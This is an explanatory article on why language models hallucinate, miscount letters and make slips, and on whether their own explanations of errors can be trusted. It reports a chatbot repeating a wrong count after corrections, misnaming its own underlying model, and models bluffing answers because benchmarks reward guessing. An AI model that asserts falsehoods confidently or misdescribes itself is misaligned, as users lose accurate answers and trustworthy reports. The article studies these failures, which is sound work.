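# Hallucinations and spelling errors in large language models, and whether a model can explain its own mistakes

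## Background: how a model writes, errs and explains itself

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. The best-known ones run the chatbots ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and Claude, made by Anthropic. Such models can draft a contract or write working software, so their simpler mistakes look strange. A model may make up a reference, miscount the letters in a six-letter word, or misspell a word it has spelled correctly many times before. If a user asks what went wrong, the model gives an explanation that is as fluent as its other writing.

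The Indian news channel WION reported a small case of this in May 2026. In a video, ChatGPT and Claude each said that the word "Google" has two Ls, when it has one. When the conversation turned to why, one chatbot spoke of a "slip of the tongue", while the other first said that it was not sure and then offered a technical explanation. The "slip of the tongue" explanation could be roughly right, since models sometimes err by chance on things they usually get right. The technical explanation could be right too, but a viewer of the clip cannot check either one without knowing where the cause of the error lay. Before trusting a chatbot's own explanation, the viewer would also need to know whether the model could have had access to that cause.

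The ChatGPT in the clip may also have been an old model. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out in April 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a much weaker model from the era of GPT-4o, released in 2024. In July, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-Live-1, which immediately failed the same sort of question. *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a video maker who goes by Husk asked the new model how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when Husk asked again in September, ChatGPT answered three, spelled the word aloud letter by letter, and repeated its answer after several corrections. Users have shared mistakes like these since at least August 2024, when Language Log's *AIs on Rs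 in "strawberry"* recorded the spread of ChatGPT's claim that "strawberry" has two Rs.

### How a model writes

A model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate piece of software, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and each token has its own number. Engineers build the tokenizer from statistics on common strings of characters. A common word such as "Google" is often a single token, while a rare name may take four or five. In *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a notice about a technical fault, OpenAI described a model's "language" as numbers that map to tokens, and said that models generate responses by random sampling based partly on probabilities.

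The probabilities come about as follows. The model takes in the context, which is all the text it has before it: the user's question, any earlier turns of the conversation, instructions from the company that the user may never see, and whatever the model itself has written so far. It passes the tokens of the context through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that this arithmetic yields along the way are the model's activations. At the end the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may run to a hundred thousand or more, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

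p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures concentrate more of the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

Suppose a chatbot has written "The word Google has" and the model gives a 55% probability to "two" as the next word, 40% to "one" and 5% to everything else (these figures are invented). If the same model answered the same question a hundred times, it would say "two" about 55 times and "one" about 40 times, but the user sees only one answer. In Husk's two videos, GPT-Live-1 answered "two" in July and apparently the same model answered "three" in September. Chance may explain the change, but so would a difference in the preceding conversation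 or an unannounced update.

The model adds each token it generates to the context, then runs the whole computation again on the longer context. Once the chatbot has written "two", "Ls" becomes a very likely next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. The basic loop has no step for deleting tokens, so a model can correct a false statement only by writing more. Financial Express' *Why Google’s AI cannot spell ‘Google’* describes such a correction. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of its search results, first gave the number of Ts in the name "Armaan" as two and then changed it to zero.

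The arithmetic depends on billions of numbers, the model's weights, which training sets in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, the company turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. It adjusts the weights further using example conversations, ratings of the model's answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. Post-training also helps explain why models are much better at some tasks than others. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who contrasted a voice mode that fumbles silly questions with a coding model that can restructure a whole code base in an hour. Karpathy argued that models are better at coding because a test either passes or fails, so training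 can reward working code directly, and because business customers pay for code. After training, the weights normally stay the same, even as people talk to the model.

### Three kinds of error

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025, one appeared in a court filing on behalf of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), a lawyer at the firm Latham & Watkins asked Claude for a properly formatted legal citation to an article, and Claude returned one with invented details. The firm's manual check missed the errors. This is typical of hallucinated citations, which look like real ones, so only someone who looks up the source will notice.

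Letter-task errors are wrong answers to questions about the letters in a word, such as the claim that "Google" has two Ls. Financial Express collected several such errors from AI Overviews, including claims that "Google" has two Ps, "Gemini" has two Ts and "journalism" has two Ds. AI Overviews had spelled "journalism" correctly next to its claim about the word. A Google spokesperson called counting within words a "known challenge" for language models.

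A slip is an occasional error on something the model usually gets right. Rowe (2026), in *Not all AI errors are hallucinations*, gives the example of "contribuves", which Claude wrote in place of "contributes". Rowe had never seen Claude misspell a word before, and he attributes the error to sampling the wrong token at one step. He compares it to a slip in transcription and notes that, unlike a hallucination, a reader can spot it at a glance. His diagnosis is reasonable, but he inferred it from one screenshot. Rerunning the same request a few hundred times would test it, because the model would nearly always spell the word correctly if the error was just bad luck in sampling.

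These kinds of error overlap. A chatbot that insists "seventeen" has three Es is also presenting a plausible falsehood as fact, and Landymore classes this as hallucination. Rowe objects that grouping errors this way hides what sort of checking each one needs. It may also hide a difference in cause, which is the better reason to separate them here. The chatbot that blamed a "slip of the tongue" was in effect claiming that its letter-task error was also a slip, and that it would probably have answered correctly on another try.

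### What a self-explanation is, and what would make it true

When a user asks a chatbot why it gave a wrong answer, the model receives a new context containing the old question, the old answer and the request for a reason. It generates this self-explanation as it generates any other text, by computing probabilities and sampling tokens. Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is in the context when the model writes its answer, so it can influence the answer, unlike a self-explanation, which the model writes afterwards.

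People still readily treat such replies as testimony. Thompson (2026) grew so frustrated with Google's AI that she interviewed it about its failings. Her article, *Google AI turns on its maker in a brutally candid interview*, ran under the claim that the AI "knows why it's not very good". An interview cannot show whether the AI does know this or has assembled a candid-sounding list of faults from complaints about Google's AI, which are easy to find in public writing, without consulting anything about itself.

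What is needed is a standard for when an explanation is true, and the usual one is counterfactual. An explanation of the form "I made this error because of C" is true if the error would have been less likely without C, everything else being equal:

P(error | C present) > P(error | C absent)

Because sampling is random, one run on each side settles very little. The test compares rates over many runs.

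If "slip of the tongue" means that chance picked an unlikely token, then C is the randomness in sampling, which can be removed by setting the temperature so low that the model always writes its most probable token. In the invented example above, "two" had 55%, so removing chance would make the error certain, and the explanation would be false. If the model had given 97% to "one" and 2% to "two", removing chance would have prevented the error, and the same words would be a true explanation.

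A technical story about tokens makes a different prediction. If the model miscounted because "Google" reached it as a single unit, then writing the word as G-o-o-g-l-e in the question ought to make the error rarer. Anyone with access to the chatbot could try this. (ChatGPT's performance on "seventeen", where it spelled the word out and still counted three, suggests that the answer will not be simple.)

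The test has two problems. If two causes are each enough to produce an error, removing one changes nothing, even though it was a real cause. It is also hard to remove one cause without changing something else. Spelling out "Google" with hyphens exposes the letters, but it also signals that the question is about letters. Experimenters who study self-explanations have to design around both problems.

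More important for the question of belief, an explanation can pass the test even if the model had no access to the cause. Newspapers and blogs have attributed miscounted letters to tokens since at least 2024, and a model trained on those articles can repeat the explanation whenever someone complains about a count. The explanation may well be correct, but the model could be repeating a common explanation that happens to fit, without having detected the cause of its own error.

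### Where the cause can lie

Some causes of an error are in the visible text that the model was continuing, its context. A leading question may have suggested the wrong number, or an earlier error may have made its own repetition more likely. When ChatGPT said "three" for the fifth time about "seventeen", its context already contained that answer four times. The model has no advantage in identifying such causes over anyone else who reads the transcript, except that it has access to any hidden instructions and the user does not. If a chatbot correctly attributes its error to a leading question, that is no evidence of self-knowledge, because a careful reader could have done the same.

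Other causes lie in the activations. For instance, the model may have represented the letters of "Google" badly, or represented them well and then failed to use that representation. Ordinary users can't see the activations, but researchers who have the weights can record them, alter them and check whether the answer changes. For ChatGPT and Claude, only the companies' staff and people they give access to can do this, while anyone with enough hardware can do it for models whose weights are public.

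In the standard design, the computation for each new token can draw on activations from earlier positions in the context, which the system has either stored or recomputes from the same text. Some of the state in which a model wrote "two" is therefore still available when the user asks why. However, the design does not pass the final probabilities forward, and the 55% in the example appears nowhere in the text. It is disputed whether models have learned to put any of the surviving state into words accurately. A model could do this only for an answer it produced itself. GPT-Live, as Willison described it in July 2026, passes harder questions to a stronger model in the background, at that time GPT-5.5, and brings the result back into the conversation. If GPT-Live then explained an error in that result, it would be explaining a computation it had not performed.

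The remaining causes lie in training or in the system that runs the model for users. Training may have rewarded guessing or included few examples of a task, and evidence of either would be in the developer's records. The system that runs the model makes the random draw that selects each token, and it can also malfunction. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonsense. OpenAI traced this to low-level programs that gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips, which led the system to pick slightly wrong numbers and therefore wrong tokens.

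Anthropic had a worse problem in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. InfoQ (2025) dates that fault to 25–28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and to 25 August–2 September for Sonnet 4. Another sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. A third, in a compiler, disrupted the choice of tokens in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, and for a time even the engineers who had the logs could not trace the complaints to a single cause.

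A user who saw one stray Thai character in those weeks could reasonably have called it a slip, and so could the model, because nothing in the conversation recorded the fault. Asking again would not have helped much with the misrouted requests. Anthropic explained that the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server as the first.

A model's statements about its training and serving come mostly from text in its training data or in the company's instructions. That text may be accurate, and Willison used voice mode's own answer that its knowledge ended in April 2024 as part of his evidence that it ran on an old model. But in the September video about "seventeen", ChatGPT Voice named GPT-6 as its underlying model. Landymore reports that an OpenAI employee corrected this in a reply to Husk, saying that the voice was still GPT-Live-1, which could have delegated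 the question to a more powerful model but had not.

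## The view that hallucinations are guesses that training rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model that had learned one wrong date would probably have repeated it. The different answers suggest that DeepSeek-V3 gave many dates a small probability each, and that sampling picked a new one each time.

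"Why Language Models Hallucinate", by four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, argues that hallucinations are guesses like these. According to the paper, pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible text. Post-training could teach it to admit the gaps, but companies compare their models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so models keep guessing. If so, hallucinations come mainly from training, because the text left out facts and because of the way people grade answers. A model keeps no record of either. At most, it might have access to how uncertain it was when it answered.

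### Why pretraining leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues showed that a model that predicts text well will also make errors, even if it was trained only on true text. A program can avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by copying out documents from its training text, but both programs are bad at predicting language, which is what pretraining optimises. They compared two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. A text generator can also be used to judge validity, so if it must do badly at judging, it must do badly at writing too.

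The construction starts with the set of all plausible statements and divides it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. It assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Now imagine an exam in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked evenly at random from E. The judge has to tell them apart. To make a judge out of a language model, the examiner looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement and accepts the statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

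err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that the model writes an error when it generates a statement.
- err_iiv is the share of exam items that the judge made from the model gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
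- δ is a gap between two quantities: the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold, and the share of the training text that those same statements make up.

The bound follows from the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of all the errors. The model gave each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together it must write them at least a tenth of the time. If the judge wrongly rejects some valid statements, then part of the training text consists of statements to which the model gives a probability of 1/|E| or less. When δ is small, the model gives the statements at or below this threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must fall on errors. The bound includes a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake can occur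 on only half of the exam.

The bound can be close to 100%, for example when a model must name the birthdays of people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information to favor any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the exam wrong. Because no date exceeds the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

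The bound constrains a model only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak measure of calibration, because it compares the model's probabilities with the real frequencies at a single threshold. They argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, it could improve its score on the training text by multiplying those probabilities by a number slightly above 1 and then rescaling all its probabilities to sum to 1. Pretraining would lead to an improvement this simple. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 fit this argument. They show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

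Kalai and colleagues claim only that base models, meaning models with no training beyond pretraining, will make errors if they fit their training text well. Their argument does not make hallucination inevitable. A database of questions and answers with a calculator attached never hallucinates if it returns "I don't know" to everything else, but it is a poor model of language.

The bound also does not explain why judging is hard in a given case, and the reason need not be a missing fact. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" lies too far back. On a matched pair of such sentences, it errs at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues also attribute miscounted letters to a fault of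 the model rather than a gap in its knowledge. Their explanation of hallucinations as guesses properly applies to facts that the model could not have worked out.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

A model cannot infer a person's birthday from their name, so it can only know the date if it has read it. To estimate how often a question will concern a fact the model never read, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose an entomologist nets 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them belong to species that she has caught exactly once. Turing's estimate is that the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species she has not caught. If many species appear only once in her sample, the population probably contains many more that she has yet to find.

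The singleton rate, sr, applies this to training text. It is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. For facts without a pattern, the paper proves that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The paper's main example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is approximately right only when N is large. With a million examples, the third term is about 0.12, which lowers the guaranteed error rate to roughly 8%. With a hundred million, the guaranteed rate is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can reach an error rate of about the singleton rate, so the bound is close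 to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

The proof uses the number of facts seen once in training to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. The errors fall on those unseen facts, so the proof does not require models to forget what they have read only once. The result also assumes that people ask about things in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Users should expect more errors than the singleton rate implies if they ask mostly about obscure people, and fewer if they ask about Einstein.

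*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes an oddity in the framework Kalai and Vempala used for a 2024 version of this result. The framework defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 paper loosens this by allowing E to be any set of errors, so E can consist of real falsehoods. It still assumes that the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that real text repeats misconceptions, which models then copy, so actual error rates may well be higher than the bound.

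### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

Most people never use a base model, and post-training gives companies a chance to teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading answers works against this. Nearly all popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has no information about someone's birthday, its expected score is 1/365 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Under this grading, a guess never scores worse than an abstention, whatever the model's confidence.

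Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both know the answers to the same 60 questions, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one in four chance of being right. One model abstains when it doesn't know the answer and scores 60. The other guesses and scores 70 on average, so it ranks higher, but it also makes about 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while the most widely used tests reward guessing.

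Their remedy is to change the scoring of the existing tests. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, t, printed in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. In the example of the two models, the one that abstains keeps its 60 points and the one that guesses falls to 70 − 90 =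 −20.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several exams for human students use or have used. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the question. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will score better than a bold one under some penalties and worse under others, and there is no way to say which model is right. If the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers.

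OpenAI's September 2025 blog post on the paper compares o4-mini, a small reasoning model from earlier that year, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small version of GPT-5, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22 | 24 |
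| Wrong answers | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with right-or-wrong grading | 22 | 24 |
| Score with 3 points off for each wrong answer | −56 | −201 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many false statements. The newer model also chose reasonably well when not to answer, since it was right on 46% of the questions it tried, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Both scores in the last row are negative, so by the 75% standard both models answered far too often. The figures are a year old and come from the models' developer. They show that two models with about the same knowledge can guess at very different rates, but not that grading caused the difference, because the models differed in many other ways.

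This is the weaker half of the argument. The paper proves that right-or-wrong grading never favours abstention, and its survey shows that such grading is common, but it includes no experiment that changes only the grading rule. An obvious test would be to post-train two copies of the same base model, one with penalties for wrong answers and one without, and count the hallucinations in each.

### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

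In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answers or abstains. They built a copy of the model's computation that was easier to interpret, using units called features. Each feature tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a famous name. They traced how features raised or lowered one another's activity, then tested their findings by turning features up or down in the original model.

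They found a group of features that make the model decline to answer and are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. A well-known name activates other features, which suppress the refusal. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replied that it did not know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the features for a known name during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport for him too.

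The same circuit may explain an unprovoked hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal, even though the model had not learned enough about him to name one of his papers.

This complicates the guessing view a little, because Kalai and colleagues write that language models are always in "test-taking" mode, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default and to guess when something overrides the default. In both accounts, the model lacks the fact it is asked for. They also suggest that a true self-explanation of the Karpathy error would be that the model recognised the name and answered without knowing a title. Nothing in the conversation reveals this, because the features are patterns in the model's activations.

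The evidence comes from a few prompts on one model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments that turned the features up and down are good evidence that the circuit exists, but they do not measure how many everyday hallucinations arise this way.

### The objection that models err on facts they hold

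The guessing view is less able to explain errors about facts that the model has learned. People also make such errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. If language models often make the same kind of error, then neither missing facts nor a reward for bluffing can fully explain their mistakes.

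Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried to separate the two kinds of error. They gave trivia and factual questions to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which had to answer from memory. They then asked each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, none of which added a hint, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If the model got the original question wrong but answered correctly under any of these conditions, they called the error a semantic illusion. If it was wrong under every condition and never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. This is narrower than the usual sense of the word, which covers any sincere-sounding account that fills a gap with invention. If the model was wrong under every condition but expressed doubt at least once, they put the question in a separate class that does not count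 as hallucination.

When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were classed as expressed doubt. Taken at face value, this counts against the guessing view, because in most cases a change of wording was enough to get the right answer from the model.

A defender of the guessing view has two replies. The first comes from the same experiment. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors, and expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. So when invited to, the models admitted doubt on most of the questions they could not answer under any wording. Kalai and colleagues would predict this of a model that bluffs because it is taking an exam. The fall looks larger than it is, though, because a question no longer counted as a confabulation if the model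 said "I don't know" to even one wording of it.

The share of semantic illusions rose only slightly, from 62% to 64%, but we can infer very little from this. One right answer under any condition fixes the label permanently, so adding a new instruction could not have reduced the share. The models may also have abstained on many of these questions when the instruction allowed it, and we could not see this from the labels.

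The other reply is that some of the "held" facts may be lucky guesses. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right in only 17% of the variants and Llama in 13%. A model that does not know the answer, but has narrowed it down enough to be right 5% of the time, would have a 40% chance of being right at least once in 10 independent attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Real attempts at the same question resemble each other, so the chances would be lower, but the test cannot rule out luck. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely, which rules out hints but not luck. A more informative test would be whether the right answer came up more often than any single wrong one, as it should if the model holds the fact weakly but not if it guessed luckily.

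Kim and colleagues have evidence that the distinction is real. They ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, none of which had access to the paraphrases or the labels. The seven that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they handled and 4% of the confabulations. Some of this gap is expected, because a question counts as a semantic illusion only if the model sometimes gets it right, so almost anything that disturbs the answer will sometimes improve it. Methods that supply outside information corrected more of the confabulations, about 20%.

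They also found that, among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read a model's activations were best at detecting confabulations, and those that relied on the doubt a model expressed in words were worst. This bears on whether a model could know that it was guessing, because its activations seem to carry some sign that it lacks the knowledge even when its answer sounds sure. Still, the uncertainty-based methods missed half of the confabulations that remained once the models were allowed to say "I don't know".

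The objection is partly right. Some errors probably do concern facts that the model has learned, and neither a singleton rate nor a penalty for guessing explains those. The lower bound still covers them, since it applies to any statement the model misclassifies, whatever the cause. The size of their share is uncertain, and results from two small models are weak evidence for what it is in the systems people use now.

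### How often current models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark with a penalty similar to the proposed one. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their score, which ranges from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and neither rewards nor penalizes abstentions. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, so a wrong answer takes away one point, the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues would use for a threshold of 50%.

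The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model makes something up when it does not have the answer. On the SimpleQA figures from 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have a rate of 26/78, or 33%, and o4-mini a rate of 75/76, or 99%. A low rate does not show that a model is useful, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero.

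*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on an earlier edition of the test, defined the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It also reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% right answers and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142%. The correct definition counts only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. These made up 46% of the total, and the model gave wrong answers to 88% of them.

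In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. On version 1.1, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. The lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 17%. The editions are not strictly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. But that change lowered most models' net scores, so it cannot explain the rise in the best score.

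The current leaderboard also shows that a model can know more than another and still give more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score is 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the published description implies, the model gets about 22% of all questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. This difference supports the guessing view's central claim, that a model's willingness to answer is separate from what it knows and that developers can change it. The benchmark asks isolated questions, and models may behave differently in the longer conversations that other benchmarks, such as HalluHard, use.

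Invented references have declined as well. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44% of the findings had expired, meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34% had weakened. One expired finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. The study is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature.

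Meanwhile, fabricated references have become more common in published papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated, conservatively, that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. In biomedicine, CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* describes an audit in The Lancet that found more than 4,000 such references, with a 12-fold rise over three years. These counts are consistent with Queen and Zou's findings because they depend on how many authors use language models and which models they use, and no paper from 2025 could have been written with a model released in 2026. UA.News reported that Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, responded to the Stanford study with a similar explanation, that more people are using the models, including older ones.

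Queen and Zou classed two related findings as weakened but not expired. Models still make up the names of software packages, and they still hallucinate in niche domains. The singleton argument predicts the most hallucinations in niche domains, because many of the facts there appear once or never in the training text. A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, but it has to recognise that it lacks the fact, and a familiar name can make that harder.

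## Miscounted letters: is the tokenizer to blame?

Unlike a question about a stranger's birthday, a question about the letters in "strawberry" contains the word needed to answer it. Models have still often answered it incorrectly. The usual explanation, which we call the hidden-letters account, is that the tokenizer hides the letters from them.

Miscounted letters have two other possible explanations besides the tokenizer. According to the weak-counting account, models count badly even when every item is visible to them. According to the likely-answer account, they tend to give answers that are common or familiar from training, regardless of the letters in the word. These explanations can be combined, and different errors may have different causes.

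### How byte-pair encoding makes tokens

Most current language models get their vocabulary from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, and joins that pair into a new unit. It then repeats the search with the new unit included, until the vocabulary is as large as the engineers want.

Suppose the sample consists of "berry" five times, "merry" three times, "her" twice and "dry" once. The letters e and r stand next to each other ten times, more than any other pair, so "er" becomes the first new token. Three more merges turn "berry" into a single token:

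| Merge | Most common pair | Times it occurs | New token | "berry" is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 10 | er | b, er, r, y |
| 2 | r + y | 9 | ry | b, er, ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 8 | erry | b, erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 5 | berry | berry |

The tokenizer keeps this list of merges and applies them in the same order to any text. "Strawberry" never occurred in the sample, so it comes out as s, t, r, a, w and berry. Real samples are enormous and produce many thousands of merges, so a common word usually ends up in very few pieces. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, shows that different models split "strawberry" in different places.

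If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", a model asked how many Rs the word has receives a number for each token, such as 8412 and 30177 (both invented), along with the numbers for the rest of the question. Nothing about 30177 indicates that "berry" contains two Rs. The model first replaces each token's number with a long list of values, called the token's embedding, which was set during training. Any information the model has about the spelling of "berry" must therefore come from training.

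### How a model can learn to spell

Training text contains a lot of indirect evidence about spelling. Words appear letter by letter in dictionaries and spelling lessons. A typing error or an unusual ending can also make the tokenizer split a familiar word differently, which exposes some of its letters. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models trained on tokens can recover correct spellings, and that researchers can identify individual letters from the embeddings.

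Counting letters is also compatible with tokens in principle. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens:

Rs in "strawberry" = Rs in "straw" + Rs in "berry" = 1 + 2 = 3

The tokenizer makes counting letters indirect, but the counts can still be recovered. A vocabulary is finite, so a model could store the number of Rs in every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word.

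Writing the word out first should help because it breaks the task into small steps. To answer immediately, a model has to retrieve the letters of each token, pick out the Rs and add them up, all in one pass through its layers. If it writes s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y first, each letter enters the context as a separate token. The model can then go through the letters one by one and write down a running total.

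### What happens when the letters are visible

If hidden letters cause the errors, revealing the letters should reduce them. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested this with 500 English words and nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 1. They set four tasks: count a given letter, say whether a string of letters occurs in the word, count all the letters, and count the distinct letters. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 82.4% of the time, while the other eight models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%.

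Xu and Ma then exposed the letters by separating them with dashes, spaces or commas, and by overriding the tokenizer so that the word reached the model as single-character tokens. Neither method consistently helped, and some models did worse. Xu and Ma concluded that this refuted the idea that models miscount because tokenization hides the letters.

That conclusion is too strong. Uzan and Pinter object that inserted characters make the input longer and unlike the text the models were trained on, which could cancel any benefit from seeing the letters. Another experiment by Xu and Ma partly answers this objection. They gave the models film reviews and other short texts written as separate characters and asked what sentiment each expressed. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with normal text. The models could evidently understand words split into letters, which suggests that the unfamiliar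 format alone does not explain why they still miscounted.

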